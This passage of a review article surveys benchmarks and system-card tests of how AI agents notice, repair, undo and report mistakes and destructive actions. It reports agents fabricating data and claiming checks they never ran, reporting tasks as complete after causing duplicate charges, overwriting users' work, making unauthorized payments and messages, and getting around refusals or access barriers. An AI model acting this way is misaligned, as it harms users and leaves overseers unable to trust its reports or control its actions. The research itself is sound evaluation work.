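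In SecondChance, by contrast, knowing the location barely helped most models, but those agents had the whole conversation in their prompt. A desktop agent that has lost its early screenshots probably gains more from learning which application to reopen. The three strongest models still failed at 58–69% of checkpoints when they knew the location.

Agents can also notice a mistake and still fail to recover from it. EvoCUA-32B noticed almost as often as Kimi-K3 but recovered much less often. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer comparison. Its benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, contains 1,216 test cases built from mistakes that 12 agents made on desktop tasks. GPT 5.1 was tested alone and with a second model, Jedi-7B, which worked out where on the screen to click. It noticed the error in 33.9% of cases alone and 34.6% with Jedi-7B. Much of its apparent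 difficulty recovering was difficulty clicking in the right place, since when resumed one step after the mistake, it completed 16.5% of tasks alone and 44.2% with Jedi-7B.

Qwen3-VL-Plus had the highest awareness in GUI-RobustEval, at 65.4%. Bu and colleagues work for the company that developed this model. They also used it to judge awareness, but its judgments matched human judgments in at least 96% of the cases they checked. Their measure is stricter than the one in OS-RecoveryEval because it counts only what an agent writes immediately after resuming.

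### Which mistakes agents fixed

When agents in OS-RecoveryEval resumed immediately after the mistake, they recovered in 48 of 619 runs without a hint, 63 with a notice and 86 with the location. The gains depended on the type of mistake.

| Type | Example | Share of failures | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Clicking the wrong button | 19.1% | 33 without a hint, and no more with hints |
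| Perception | Misreading a value or page | 36.1% | A notice added 13 |
| Planning | Using the wrong date range or inventing data | 21.2% | None without a hint; the location added 19 to the total with a notice |
| Termination | Stopping too early or running out of steps | 23.5% | Only two, even with the location |

An execution error usually shows on the next screenshot, so an agent can fix it without being told. An agent may catch a perception error by looking again, and being told about the error gives it a reason to look. A planning error can leave every screen looking normal. In one run, EvoCUA-32B needed a wage from the user's most recent tax return, for 2024, but opened the 2023 return, and nothing on that page looked wrong.

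Termination errors include wrong decisions to stop too early, but over half are cases where the agent ran out of steps. Running out of steps is not in itself a mistaken action and may leave nothing to undo.

GUI-RobustEval shows a similar pattern. On average, five agents completed the task after 45.4% of typing errors and 43.1% of clicks on the wrong control, but only 12.7% of errors in which the agent had worked on the wrong file, cell range or slide. Wrong-target errors are also especially likely to cause lasting damage, because the agent may change something the user never asked it to touch.

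### Repairing the symptom instead of the source

One failed run shows how a mistake spreads. A user asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to find every recurring charge in a bank account, write a memo listing the three or four most expensive, and publish a humorous post about them on a professional network. The post also had to give the number of open positions in a betting application.

At step 4, the agent opened the bank's bill-payment page, which listed seven automatic payments, but opened none of them. The root cause came at step 14, when the agent, after looking only at the user's investments, decided that it had finished with the charges and left the bank's site. At step 32, it wrote a memo listing Adobe Creative Cloud, a gym membership, Netflix and Spotify Premium, with prices. None of these appeared in any application. It saved the memo at step 54 and copied the list into a post at step 63, adding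 that it had checked the betting application, which it had never opened. It published the post at step 64.

Suppose an agent resumes this run when the draft post is on the screen. The obvious fault is the missing count of open positions, so the agent may look up the number, correct the sentence and finish, which Hu and colleagues call "symptom patching". The list of subscriptions looks plausible, but it matches the memo only because the agent copied it from there. To find the real error, the agent has to doubt both documents and return to the bank.

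In 1,539 of the 2,250 checkpoints, the mistake had spread across at least two applications. Without a hint, agents returned to the application where it began in 33% of these runs. None of the other runs ended in recovery, but they can't all be symptom patching, because agents usually hadn't noticed that anything was wrong and may have just carried on with the task. The runs with the notice are better evidence of symptom patching, because those agents knew there was an error. They still returned to its source in only 39% of runs, compared with 93% when they also had the location.

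Only about one in ten of the runs that returned to the source ended in recovery, regardless of the hint. This is weak evidence of how well capable agents repair mistakes, because 83% of the checkpoints came from the three weakest models, which completed only 5–18% of tasks from a clean start. Many of these agents would probably have failed even with no mistake to repair.

An agent that repaired the source after step 64 would still have left some damage. It could rewrite the memo, but people might already have read the post.

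### When the evidence leaves the context window

Every agent in OS-RecoveryEval kept its 20 most recent screenshots, so the screenshot from the moment of the mistake was still available 15 steps later. At 20 steps it was at the edge of the 20-screenshot window, and at 25 it was gone. The table combines results from the three strongest models, without hints.

| Steps after the mistake | Recovered | Rate |
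|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 of 137 | 23% |
| 5 | 17 of 86 | 20% |
| 10 | 11 of 66 | 17% |
| 15 | 6 of 45 | 13% |
| 20 | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| 25 | 0 of 19 | 0% |

No model recovered at 25 steps, and Hu and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the lost screenshot. The samples are too small to tell a sudden collapse from a steady decline. If the three strongest models still had a 10% chance of recovering, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no successes in 19 runs. Across all six models, recoveries fell from 5 of 247 at 20 steps to 0 of 180 at 25. If recovery were equally likely at both distances, there would be about a 6% chance that all five successes came at 20 steps.

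The open-weight agents' behavior after resuming is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on their rare successes. They returned to the source application less often as the distance grew, and the rate dropped abruptly once the screenshot was gone.

Success also drops with distance from the mistake even while the screenshot is still available. In GUI-RobustEval, GPT 5.1's success rate fell from 16.5% one step after the mistake to 11.2% five steps after it, and Qwen3-VL-Plus's fell from 46.1% to 33.5%. By the later step, the agent has more work to redo, and its history contains more steps it took assuming the mistake was correct. In OS-RecoveryEval, the later checkpoints also include only mistakes that had stayed hidden for that long, and these may be harder to repair. Testing the effect of the lost screenshot directly would require resuming agents from the same checkpoint with different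 numbers of screenshots.

An agent may lose the most useful screenshot before it loses the one that shows the mistake. In the subscription run, the list of seven payments appeared at step 4, ten steps before the root cause. An agent resuming at step 24 could still see where it left the bank's site, but not the payment list it should have read.

### Whether more capable agents recover better

In OS-RecoveryEval, the six models rank in almost the same order by clean-start success as by recovery without hints (rank correlation 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings). Only neighbouring models with similar recovery rates change places. This supports the view that more capable agents recover more often, although six models with clean-start success ranging from 5% to 85% are an easy test of that view.

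The absolute recovery rates are low, but GPT 5.5's rate of 21.7% is not directly comparable with its 85.0% success rate from a clean start, because its checkpoints came only from the 27 tasks it had failed in all three attempts. On those tasks, it did better after resuming than it had from a clean start, perhaps because the annotators had removed its earlier mistakes and it received a fresh allowance of steps.

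The selection also leaves out every mistake an agent fixed in time, because the root cause is by definition an action the agent never undid. This helps explain why the rates are so far below the 54.8% that ReInBench found for desktop errors in ordinary runs. It also means these rates cannot be used as *r* in the damage formula.

Stronger agents may also face harder mistakes in this test. Execution errors, which are the easiest to fix, make up 9.7% of the checkpoints from the three strongest models and 20.1% of those from the other three. If all six models had faced the same mistakes, the gap between the stronger and weaker ones might have been wider.

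*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had different agents continue from the same mistakes, in phone applications instead of desktop ones. People found the 80 mistakes in its main set by reviewing runs from six agents step by step. The tested agents were not warned about the mistake, and the prompt presented the earlier actions as their own. The table compares the percentage of the same 80 tasks that agents completed from a clean start and after the mistake.

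| Agent | Clean start | After the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun (with Gemini Flash 3.0) | 78.75 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 53.75 | 26.25 |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 51.25 | 53.75 |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 40.0 | 27.5 |

When the researchers repeated the recovery test with six agents, each agent's results varied by 2.5 to 8.75 points. The small changes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Flash 3.8 could therefore be noise, but the drop for GUI-Owl-32B is too large to be noise. GUI-Owl-32B, which was trained to operate screens, was about as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro from a clean start but only about half as good after a mistake. Success from a clean start therefore doesn't reliably predict recovery when agents have been trained differently.

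The MobileRun harness adds steps for reassessing the situation and replanning. With the same underlying model, it raised the recovery rate from 27.5% to 67.5%, although it raised clean-start success by almost as much.

Recovery also depended on which agent had made the mistake. Mobile-Agent-v3-32B recovered from 14 of 17 mistakes by Gemini Flash 3.0 but only 3 of 10 of its own. None of the six source agents recovered from more than one of the ten mistakes by Qwen3-VL-2B, the weakest of them. A weak agent's mistakes can therefore be hard to recover from, although the numbers are small and the mistakes came from different tasks.

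Lim and colleagues also compared models with and without explicit reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Terra's recovery rate from 27.5% to 45.0%, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B recovered only 17.5% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the standard version. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps only when the training for it included screen tasks. But Qwen's reasoning version also did much worse from a clean start, at 11.25% compared with 36.25%, so the problem was not specific to recovery.

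In a larger set of 312 mistakes labelled by a language model, the best kind of help depended on when the mistake happened. Returning the agent to the step before the mistake raised the success rate by 8.8 percentage points if the mistake came after at most three steps, but by 3.4 points if it came after seven or more. The researchers also left the mistake in place and supplied one next action, taken either from a run that had gone on to succeed or from one that had failed. For early mistakes, the successful run's action raised the success rate no more than the failed run's, but for late ones it raised it by 5.9 points more.

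### Returning to an earlier state

These success rates don't measure whether the agent put things back as they were. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Lost in Recovery*, using a method called RETRACE.

They replayed each successful run three times and kept only those that succeeded every time. They then stopped a run partway through and had the same model deliberately do something unrelated to the task for one step or about five. If the resulting state failed the task's test, they used it as a checkpoint.

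Suppose that the run originally consisted of actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and that the detour began after action *a*ₖ. The agent has restored the earlier state if it passes two tests:

1. Carrying out the remaining original actions, *a*ₖ₊₁ to *a*ₙ, still completes the task.
2. The screenshot matches the one from before the detour, with a similarity score of at least 0.99 out of 1.

The first test can detect changes that a screenshot doesn't show, such as an altered settings file, but only if they affect the rest of the task. An agent that deleted an unrelated file during the detour could pass both tests without restoring it.

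Bang and colleagues compared spontaneous recovery, in which the agent continued with its task, with instructed recovery, in which it was prompted to return to the earlier state and shown the target screenshot. After short detours, instructed recovery succeeded 17.86 percentage points more often on average across Linux and Windows. The gains were largest for general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and smaller for EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which were trained specifically to use computers.

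The researchers conclude that agents are able to recover but don't use this ability. The instructed agents could often repair the state, but they did not have to notice the mistake, find it or decide what the correct state looked like. The detours were also meant to be drastic, whereas many natural errors leave the screen looking normal.

The spontaneous recovery rates probably understate how often agents dealt with the error. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 27.0% with a limit of two steps to 6.4% with a limit of ten, and GPT-5.4's fell from 17.9% to 5.2%. If an agent undid the detour in two steps and then made progress for eight more, its screen would no longer match the earlier screenshot, so RETRACE would count the attempt as a failure. EvoCUA-32B was more clearly unable to recover, since its rate never exceeded 2%, even with the shortest limit.

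### Whether restoration improves task success

Bang and colleagues then added instructed recovery to ordinary runs on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. A separate language model watched for errors and chose the step to return to. The agent's own model then tried to restore the state at that step before continuing. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over two runs of the benchmark.

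| Model | Without recovery | With recovery | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27 ± 0.70 | 71.81 ± 1.51 | +1.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76 ± 0.64 | 41.56 ± 4.14 | +2.80 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25 ± 1.55 | 15.74 ± 0.65 | −1.51 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88 ± 4.39 | 51.55 ± 2.54 | −3.33 |

None of the four models' changes clearly exceeds the noise. If the ± values are standard deviations, each change is 0.9 to 1.3 times its standard error. With only two runs of each setup, a change would have to be more than four times its standard error to be statistically significant. The results therefore don't establish the paper's claim that accurate recovery helps while weak recovery does harm.

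A second experiment, with three runs of each setup, gives slightly better evidence of a benefit. Qwen3.5-9B completed 39.38% of tasks without recovery, and four versions of the recovery prompt raised this by 0.8 to 4.9 points. The largest gain is 3.8 times its standard error, which would be fairly convincing if only one version had been tested, but it is the best of four results. The other three gains could be due to chance.

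Having the harness restore an earlier state looked more promising. The researchers took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and replayed its recorded actions up to a point before the error. The agent succeeded more often when it continued from there than when it started over, especially when it had few attempts. Like any restart, this works only if the harness can reset the computer.

Failed restorations can cause new mistakes. After each restoration attempt, the harness removed the later steps from the agent's history and told the agent that the environment had been restored, even if it hadn't been. In one run, a terminal window covered the document the agent was supposed to edit. The agent continued as if the font menu were still open and scrolled down to look for Times New Roman.

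## Experiments with deliberately injected failures

Experimenters can cause a failure on purpose, for example by disabling a tool or dropping its reply, whereas checkpoint experiments depend on the mistakes that agents happen to make. Experimenters can also choose when the fault occurs, and so test the same fault before, during or after a payment. They can add a matched run, in which the same agent attempts the same task without the fault. If the agent fails both runs, the injected fault is probably not the cause.

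Most injected faults are not silent, so an agent that handles timeouts well may still fail to notice that it changed the wrong phone line. The agent also doesn't cause the injected fault, and makes a mistake only if it responds badly, for instance by repeating an action that had already worked.

### A payment with a lost confirmation

In the subscription renewal described earlier, the payment service charges the customer, say, $1,200, but the agent sees only a timeout, so a retry would charge the customer again.

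The agent would have seen the same timeout if its request had never reached the service. In that case, a retry would have been correct, and giving up would have left the subscription unrenewed. The agent can't determine from the error message whether the request reached the service, so it has to look up the customer's charges or retry in a way that cannot charge the customer twice.

### Measuring recovery with matched runs

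The main study in UndoBench, which Sah and colleagues released in October 2026, covered 12 business workflows, such as wire transfers, database changes and pages to an on-call engineer. The researchers tested two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, with two agent frameworks and three recovery methods. They repeated each combination 20 times per workflow, which gave 2,880 pairs of runs. Each pair had a normal run and a faulted run from the same starting conditions. In the faulted run, the service made the requested change but its confirmation never arrived.

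The conditional recovery rate counts only the pairs in which the agent could do the task when nothing went wrong:

conditional recovery rate = pairs where both runs succeeded ÷ pairs where the normal run succeeded

The normal run succeeded in 2,406 of the 2,880 pairs (83.54%). In 1,124 of those 2,406 pairs, the faulted run also succeeded, for a conditional recovery rate of 46.72%. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall success rate under faults:

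0.8354 × 0.4672 = 0.3903, or 39.03%

The multiplication is exact here because no agent that failed without the fault succeeded with it. Otherwise, those successes would have to be added to the product.

One storage workflow shows why the matched runs matter. Agents failed all 240 of its normal runs, so their failures on it under faults are not evidence of how well they recover. These failures lower the 39.03% figure but not the 46.72% one.

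A run succeeded only if it made every required change exactly once. Under naive retry, in which the harness resends a failed call up to three times, 53.33% of trials (512 of 960) produced a duplicate effect.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result without acting again. In the subscription example, the retry would return the receipt for the first $1,200 charge. If the original request had been lost on the way, the service would have no record of the key and would charge the customer as normal. The agent can therefore retry safely without knowing whether the first request arrived.

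A call and its retry must carry the same key. UndoBench's harness computes the key from the task, the tool's name and the arguments, so identical calls in a task always get the same key. This assumes that an agent never intends to make the same call twice in one task, so a customer who wanted two identical gift cards might receive only one.

The service must also check the key. If it doesn't, it treats the two requests as separate and carries out both. In UndoBench, services checked keys in only three of the 12 workflows. The table shows the conditional recovery rate for workflows grouped by how the service handled a repeated request.

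| Service's response to a repeated request | Workflows | Naive retry | With keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects it, or repeating it changes nothing | 3 | 88.9% | 93.8% |
| Checks for a key | 3 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Carries it out again | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 12 | 42.8% | 53.5% |

Attaching keys lowered the share of trials with duplicates from 53.33% to 45.42%, and the whole reduction came from two payment workflows. With only 12 workflows, the gain in recovery is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is 0 to 24 percentage points).

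The third method, EvoUndo-RB1, kept a local log of the agent's changes and recovered 43.9% of the time, barely better than naive retry. The log could record that the agent had sent a request, but not whether the service had acted on it.

### Separating the model from the machinery

These results depend heavily on how many of the benchmark's services checked keys. Sah and colleagues made the services in all 12 workflows check keys and tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The conditional recovery rate rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, and none of the 960 trials produced a duplicate. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the model had called any tool.

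The main study does not show whether stronger models recover better. On tasks that both Llama models could do, the larger model recovered 44.50% of the time and the smaller one 54.17%, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 27 points in favour of the smaller model to 8 points in favour of the larger. The agent framework made almost no difference.

With naive retry, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered 21.08% of the time and GLM-5.2 21.89%, about half the rate of the small models. This is weak evidence about the models' judgment, because the harness may have resent many requests before the models could respond. In the main study, a fault added 0.86 tool calls to the average run but only 0.28 model calls.

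### Failures before and during a change

Sah and colleagues also moved the fault to other points in four workflows, again using the two commercial models. They added a method that, before retrying a change, checks whether it has already happened. The table gives conditional recovery rates in percent.

| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.2 | 0 | 43.1 |
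| Idempotency keys | 77.4 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Local log | 76.7 | 0 | 45.6 |
| Check before retrying | 76.9 | 25.9 | 75.0 |

Retrying is safe when the fault occurs before the change, because there is nothing to duplicate, so the methods perform alike. A fault partway through leaves the change half-finished. An idempotency key can stop the service from repeating one call, but it can't finish or undo a series of steps.

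Checking helped with partial changes in only one of the four workflows, which replaced an online service with a new version. The check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent only had to redirect traffic to it. In a workflow using git, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked further commands. The agent had no way to clear the lock, so it could not finish.

### When the model decides whether to retry

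LIMBO, the benchmark of duplicated writes mentioned earlier, gives the model more control. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services. In the basic setup, each model saw the timeout and chose what to do. Six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caused duplicates in only 0.5% of runs with a lost confirmation. They usually read the records before retrying. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4-mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, caused duplicates in 18% of such runs.

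The instructions included a sentence requiring the models to carry out every action exactly once. Across all faults that could be resolved by checking the records, removing that sentence raised the duplicate rate from 4% to 7% for the frontier models and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones.

Checking for a charge before retrying can fail to prevent a duplicate if the original request is delayed instead of lost. In one test, the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. An agent that checked after 20 seconds would find no charge, retry, and create a second charge. Frontier models caused duplicates in 56% of these runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%.

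When the network delivered a request twice, each frontier model caused duplicates in about 74% of runs. The agent received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check, and only an idempotency key attached to the request in advance could have prevented the second action. Like many natural errors but few other injected faults, this one produces no visible sign of failure.

Agents caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to check the records (13%) than when they could check immediately (28%). Without records to consult, they usually asked a human operator, who knew what had happened. Agents that could check often trusted outdated results.

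The surrounding software again had a large effect. When Li added automatic retries in the software beneath the model, the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, and four models of different ability had nearly the same duplicate rate. Offering idempotency keys on every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, because the models attached them without further help.

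Agents rarely disclosed these errors. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The duplicate counts overstate lasting damage because they include charges that an agent later refunded. However, the reports would have given a user little reason to look for the charges that remained.

### Finding another route

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could find another way to finish a task when a tool was permanently unavailable and retrying could not help. They turned database queries into 4,450 functions and 830 questions, and each question had at least two separate solutions. An agent had to search for suitable functions and combine them. When it called one that would have worked, the environment disabled that function and told the agent to try another.

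| Model | Correct without failures | Correct with failures | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |

Gemini answered the most questions correctly in both conditions but lost a larger share of its accuracy than GPT-4o did. Among Llama and Qwen models of different sizes, larger models generally answered more questions but were no more resilient to failures.

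Much of the difficulty was in finding the right function. In more than half of the failed attempts, it never appeared in the agent's search results. When the prompt contained only the three functions needed for the two solutions, the injected failures barely affected Qwen 2.5 72B. A low score in the full test therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent ignored the error message.

The researchers also gave agents only irrelevant functions, which made the questions impossible to answer. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying until it ran out of turns. This persistence wasted time but did no other harm, because the functions could read data but not change it.

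### Errors planted in tool calls

Experimenters can also plant a mistake in the agent's own history. In *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the planted mistakes included choosing the wrong tool, inventing a tool and passing wrong arguments. Other examples contained outside failures such as timeouts. The dataset has 1,490 basic examples and 1,250 harder versions with additions such as long, irrelevant conversations. The researchers scored whether a model detected a planted mistake and produced the right next call, or, after an outside failure, whether it retried a few times and then moved on or stopped.

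GPT-4o scored highest overall of the 14 models, at 69.0 out of 100. Qwen2.5-72B scored 65.7 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 65.2. Models that were better at using tools generally scored higher, but the three models trained specifically for tool use scored between 0.1 and 33.8.

The ranking also depends on how the score weights different skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right tool for a correction almost as often as GPT-4o (84.9% versus 86.1%), but scored only 55.8 overall. Nearly half of the score depends on skipping a failed step or stopping, where Claude did much worse.

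Wrong-tool errors were hard to spot when the arguments were valid, because the tool then returned a normal result. The other planted mistakes often triggered an error message, which may be one reason scores on CRITICTOOL look better than recovery in ordinary runs. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o recovered from only 17–54% of its errors on four existing tests, depending on the test. The measures differ, however, because CRITICTOOL scores the next call and not the whole repair.

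*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) combined planted errors with natural ones from recorded runs. Its 10,626 cases involve plans in which some tool calls can run at the same time and others must wait for earlier results. The agent must diagnose the error and revise the plan. A language model scored most aspects of the answers and gave the same score as human annotators about 81% of the time. The table shows results for selected models on the harder cases, in which errors had spread over several rounds.

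| Model | Diagnosis | Replanning | Overall score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 66.9 | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 71.1 | 57.0 | 66.5 | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8 | 41.6 | 59.2 | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 32.6 | 44.7 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.1 | 26.7 | 41.1 | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.4 | 25.5 | 36.9 | 88.8% |

Stronger models generally did better, but models that were good at diagnosis were not always good at replanning. GPT-5.2 had the best diagnosis score but ranked well below Claude Opus 4.6 at replanning. Most of these differences did not show up in task completion, because an agent with a poor plan could still finish after extra calls.

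Guan and colleagues examined two models by error type, and unnecessary calls were the hardest errors for both to diagnose. Such calls often succeed and produce no error message. In these simulated tasks they mostly wasted effort, but an unnecessary call to a real payment service could charge a customer twice.

### Unreliable tools

In *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026), tools fail at random instead of at a chosen moment. The benchmark has 5,040 tasks and 30 simulated tools with a base success rate of 80%. Failures include timeouts, invalid inputs and calculation errors, and an agent has ten turns to finish. The researchers tested four kinds of instructions: the task alone, a request to reason step by step, a plan designed to cope with tool failures, and a plan with deliberate flaws.

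Agents succeeded 51.4% of the time on average when given only the task, 50.8% when asked to reason step by step, and 62.1% when given the good plan. Stronger models had no clear advantage. Given only the task, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. With the good plan, GPT-4o-mini did better than o3, at 67.7% versus 58.5%.

Ao and colleagues report that replacing the good plan with a flawed one lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate by 5.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 40.1. Gemini's rate may have fallen further because it followed the flawed plan more closely. The tools were unreliable under all four kinds of instruction, so the scores reflect both recovery and the basic ability to do the task.

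*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares runs with and without tool failures. The test includes cases where the agent should retry, switch to an equivalent tool or recognize that no solution remains. Performance fell with tool failures in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten sets of tasks, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents on solvable tasks with unreliable tools. It attributes their failures more to missed signs of trouble and ineffective recovery than to a shortage of tool calls or computing time, so longer runs may not solve the problem.

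## Tests of whether agents avoid, revert and report destructive actions

The experiments described so far start after something has gone wrong. Model developers also test whether their agents do damage in the first place, for example by deleting a user's work while tidying a folder. OpenAI reports such tests in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Some of the tests compare several generations of models on the same tasks.

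Avoiding damage lowers the error rate *e* in the damage formula, and undoing it cleanly raises the recovery rate *r*. Reporting it truthfully changes neither rate. An agent can be good at one of these three tasks and bad at another.

### Leaving a user's edits alone

A programming agent often works in the same folder as the person it is helping. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives "reset the branch" as an example of a harmless-sounding request that can lead to data loss. An agent might respond by running `git reset --hard`, which returns the project's files to their last committed version and discards later edits, including any the person made.

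OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the run. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a second model that played the user and made conflicting edits, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. It also added instructions to the Codex program for the agent to ask about conflicting edits before continuing.

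To measure the effect, the company built a test of whether agents preserve a user's changes and avoid destructive actions. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76 out of 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, halving the gap to a perfect score. A copy of the results on OwnYourAI's website lists three older models: GPT-5-Codex (0.66), GPT-5.1-Codex (0.70) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (0.75). Scores were already rising slowly before the new training. The larger jump that followed is probably due to the training, but the test closely resembles what the model had practised.

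### Undoing only the agent's own changes

A user may also ask an agent to undo its work. If the user has been editing the same files, the agent must remove its own changes and keep the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a test of this based on long, difficult runs. The table shows the results next to those for avoidance, with all scores out of 1.

| Model | Destructive actions avoided | User's work preserved | Perfect reversion |
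|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at avoiding damage, but it almost never reverted its work cleanly. Learning to leave a user's edits alone during a task evidently did not teach it to tell those edits from its own afterwards. An agent can avoid damage by not touching anything unfamiliar, but to revert its work it has to know who made each change. Uncommitted edits have no recorded author, so the agent has to rely on its own history, which the harness may have compacted by the end of a long run.

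GPT-5.5's reversion score was almost three times GPT-5.4's. OpenAI had trained its agents to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting simulated user work, so here too the test measured a behavior that the training had targeted.

The system card does not define the two reversion scores precisely. If they are shares of runs, and a perfect reversion requires keeping all of the user's work, then among the runs that kept the user's work, GPT-5.4 fully removed its own changes in 34% and GPT-5.5 in 91%. GPT-5.5 therefore improved mostly by removing its own changes more thoroughly, while protection of the user's work hardly changed.

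On the same reading, GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of runs. These failures are repair attempts that cause new damage, counted as *h* in the formula. The runs were chosen to be challenging, so *h* should be lower in ordinary work, but an agent that usually avoids destructive commands can clearly still cause damage when asked to undo something.

### Avoiding damage and finishing the task

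A test that measures only whether agents avoid destructive actions favours overly cautious agents, since an agent can pass by doing nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a score for both avoiding damage and completing the task correctly. The experimenters placed user changes and data in the workspace where an agent might overwrite them. The last column of the table divides the combined score by the avoidance score.

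| Model | Avoided damage | Avoided damage and completed the task | Completion when damage was avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, overwrote data more often than GPT-5.5 but completed slightly more of the tasks in which it did no damage. The two models therefore tied on the combined score. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the more capable ones did better on both measures.

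The comparison between generations is uncertain because the method changed. OpenAI had evaluated and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them. It does not specify which instructions GPT-5.5 received here. If GPT-5.5 still had the cautionary ones, their removal explains part of the drop from 0.88 to 0.83. Users still experience that drop if the product no longer includes those instructions.

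The results include no reversion score for GPT-5.6, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5's improvement carried over. The Decoder reported that, outside tests, GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it ran without protective isolation.

### Damage in office software

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test, set in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. Ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and similar-looking resources, like the two nearly identical phone numbers in the roaming example, make mistakes likely, but every task has a safe solution.

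The models attempted the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must pause for the user's approval. The table gives the percentage of cases with each unwanted outcome. The rates for individual outcomes must be based on different sets of tasks, since one is higher than the overall rate.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
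|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Unauthorized external message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Astra took no destructive actions even without the policy, and Sol took none once the policy was added. For this outcome, a written instruction was therefore as effective as a new generation of model. The published table gives no sample sizes. If there were 500 cases, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, even with no destructive actions observed.

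Payments and messages probably cause more lasting damage, because neither can be fully undone. With the policy in place, Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of cases. The test scores what happened but not how the agent responded afterward, so it doesn't measure how often agents revert their actions.

More capable models did not always have fewer unwanted outcomes. Terra had fewer than Sol both without the policy (13.5%, compared with 18.8%) and with it (5.7%, compared with 8.0%), although Sol had done slightly better at avoiding overwritten files. Sol may have had more because it tries harder to finish tasks. OpenAI found that in coding work it could be "overly persistent in pursuing user goals".

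An easier test by the company, which checked whether agents asked for confirmation as instructed, had shown little sign of these problems. Every model from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 scored at least 0.98 on financial transactions.

### Stopping at the right moment

Two tests of Astra begin just after an agent has met a barrier. In one, a separate model that reviews risky commands in Codex has refused one and told the agent not to try anything similar. The agent passes if it ends the task or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries or gets around the block. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other test, the barrier is part of the environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

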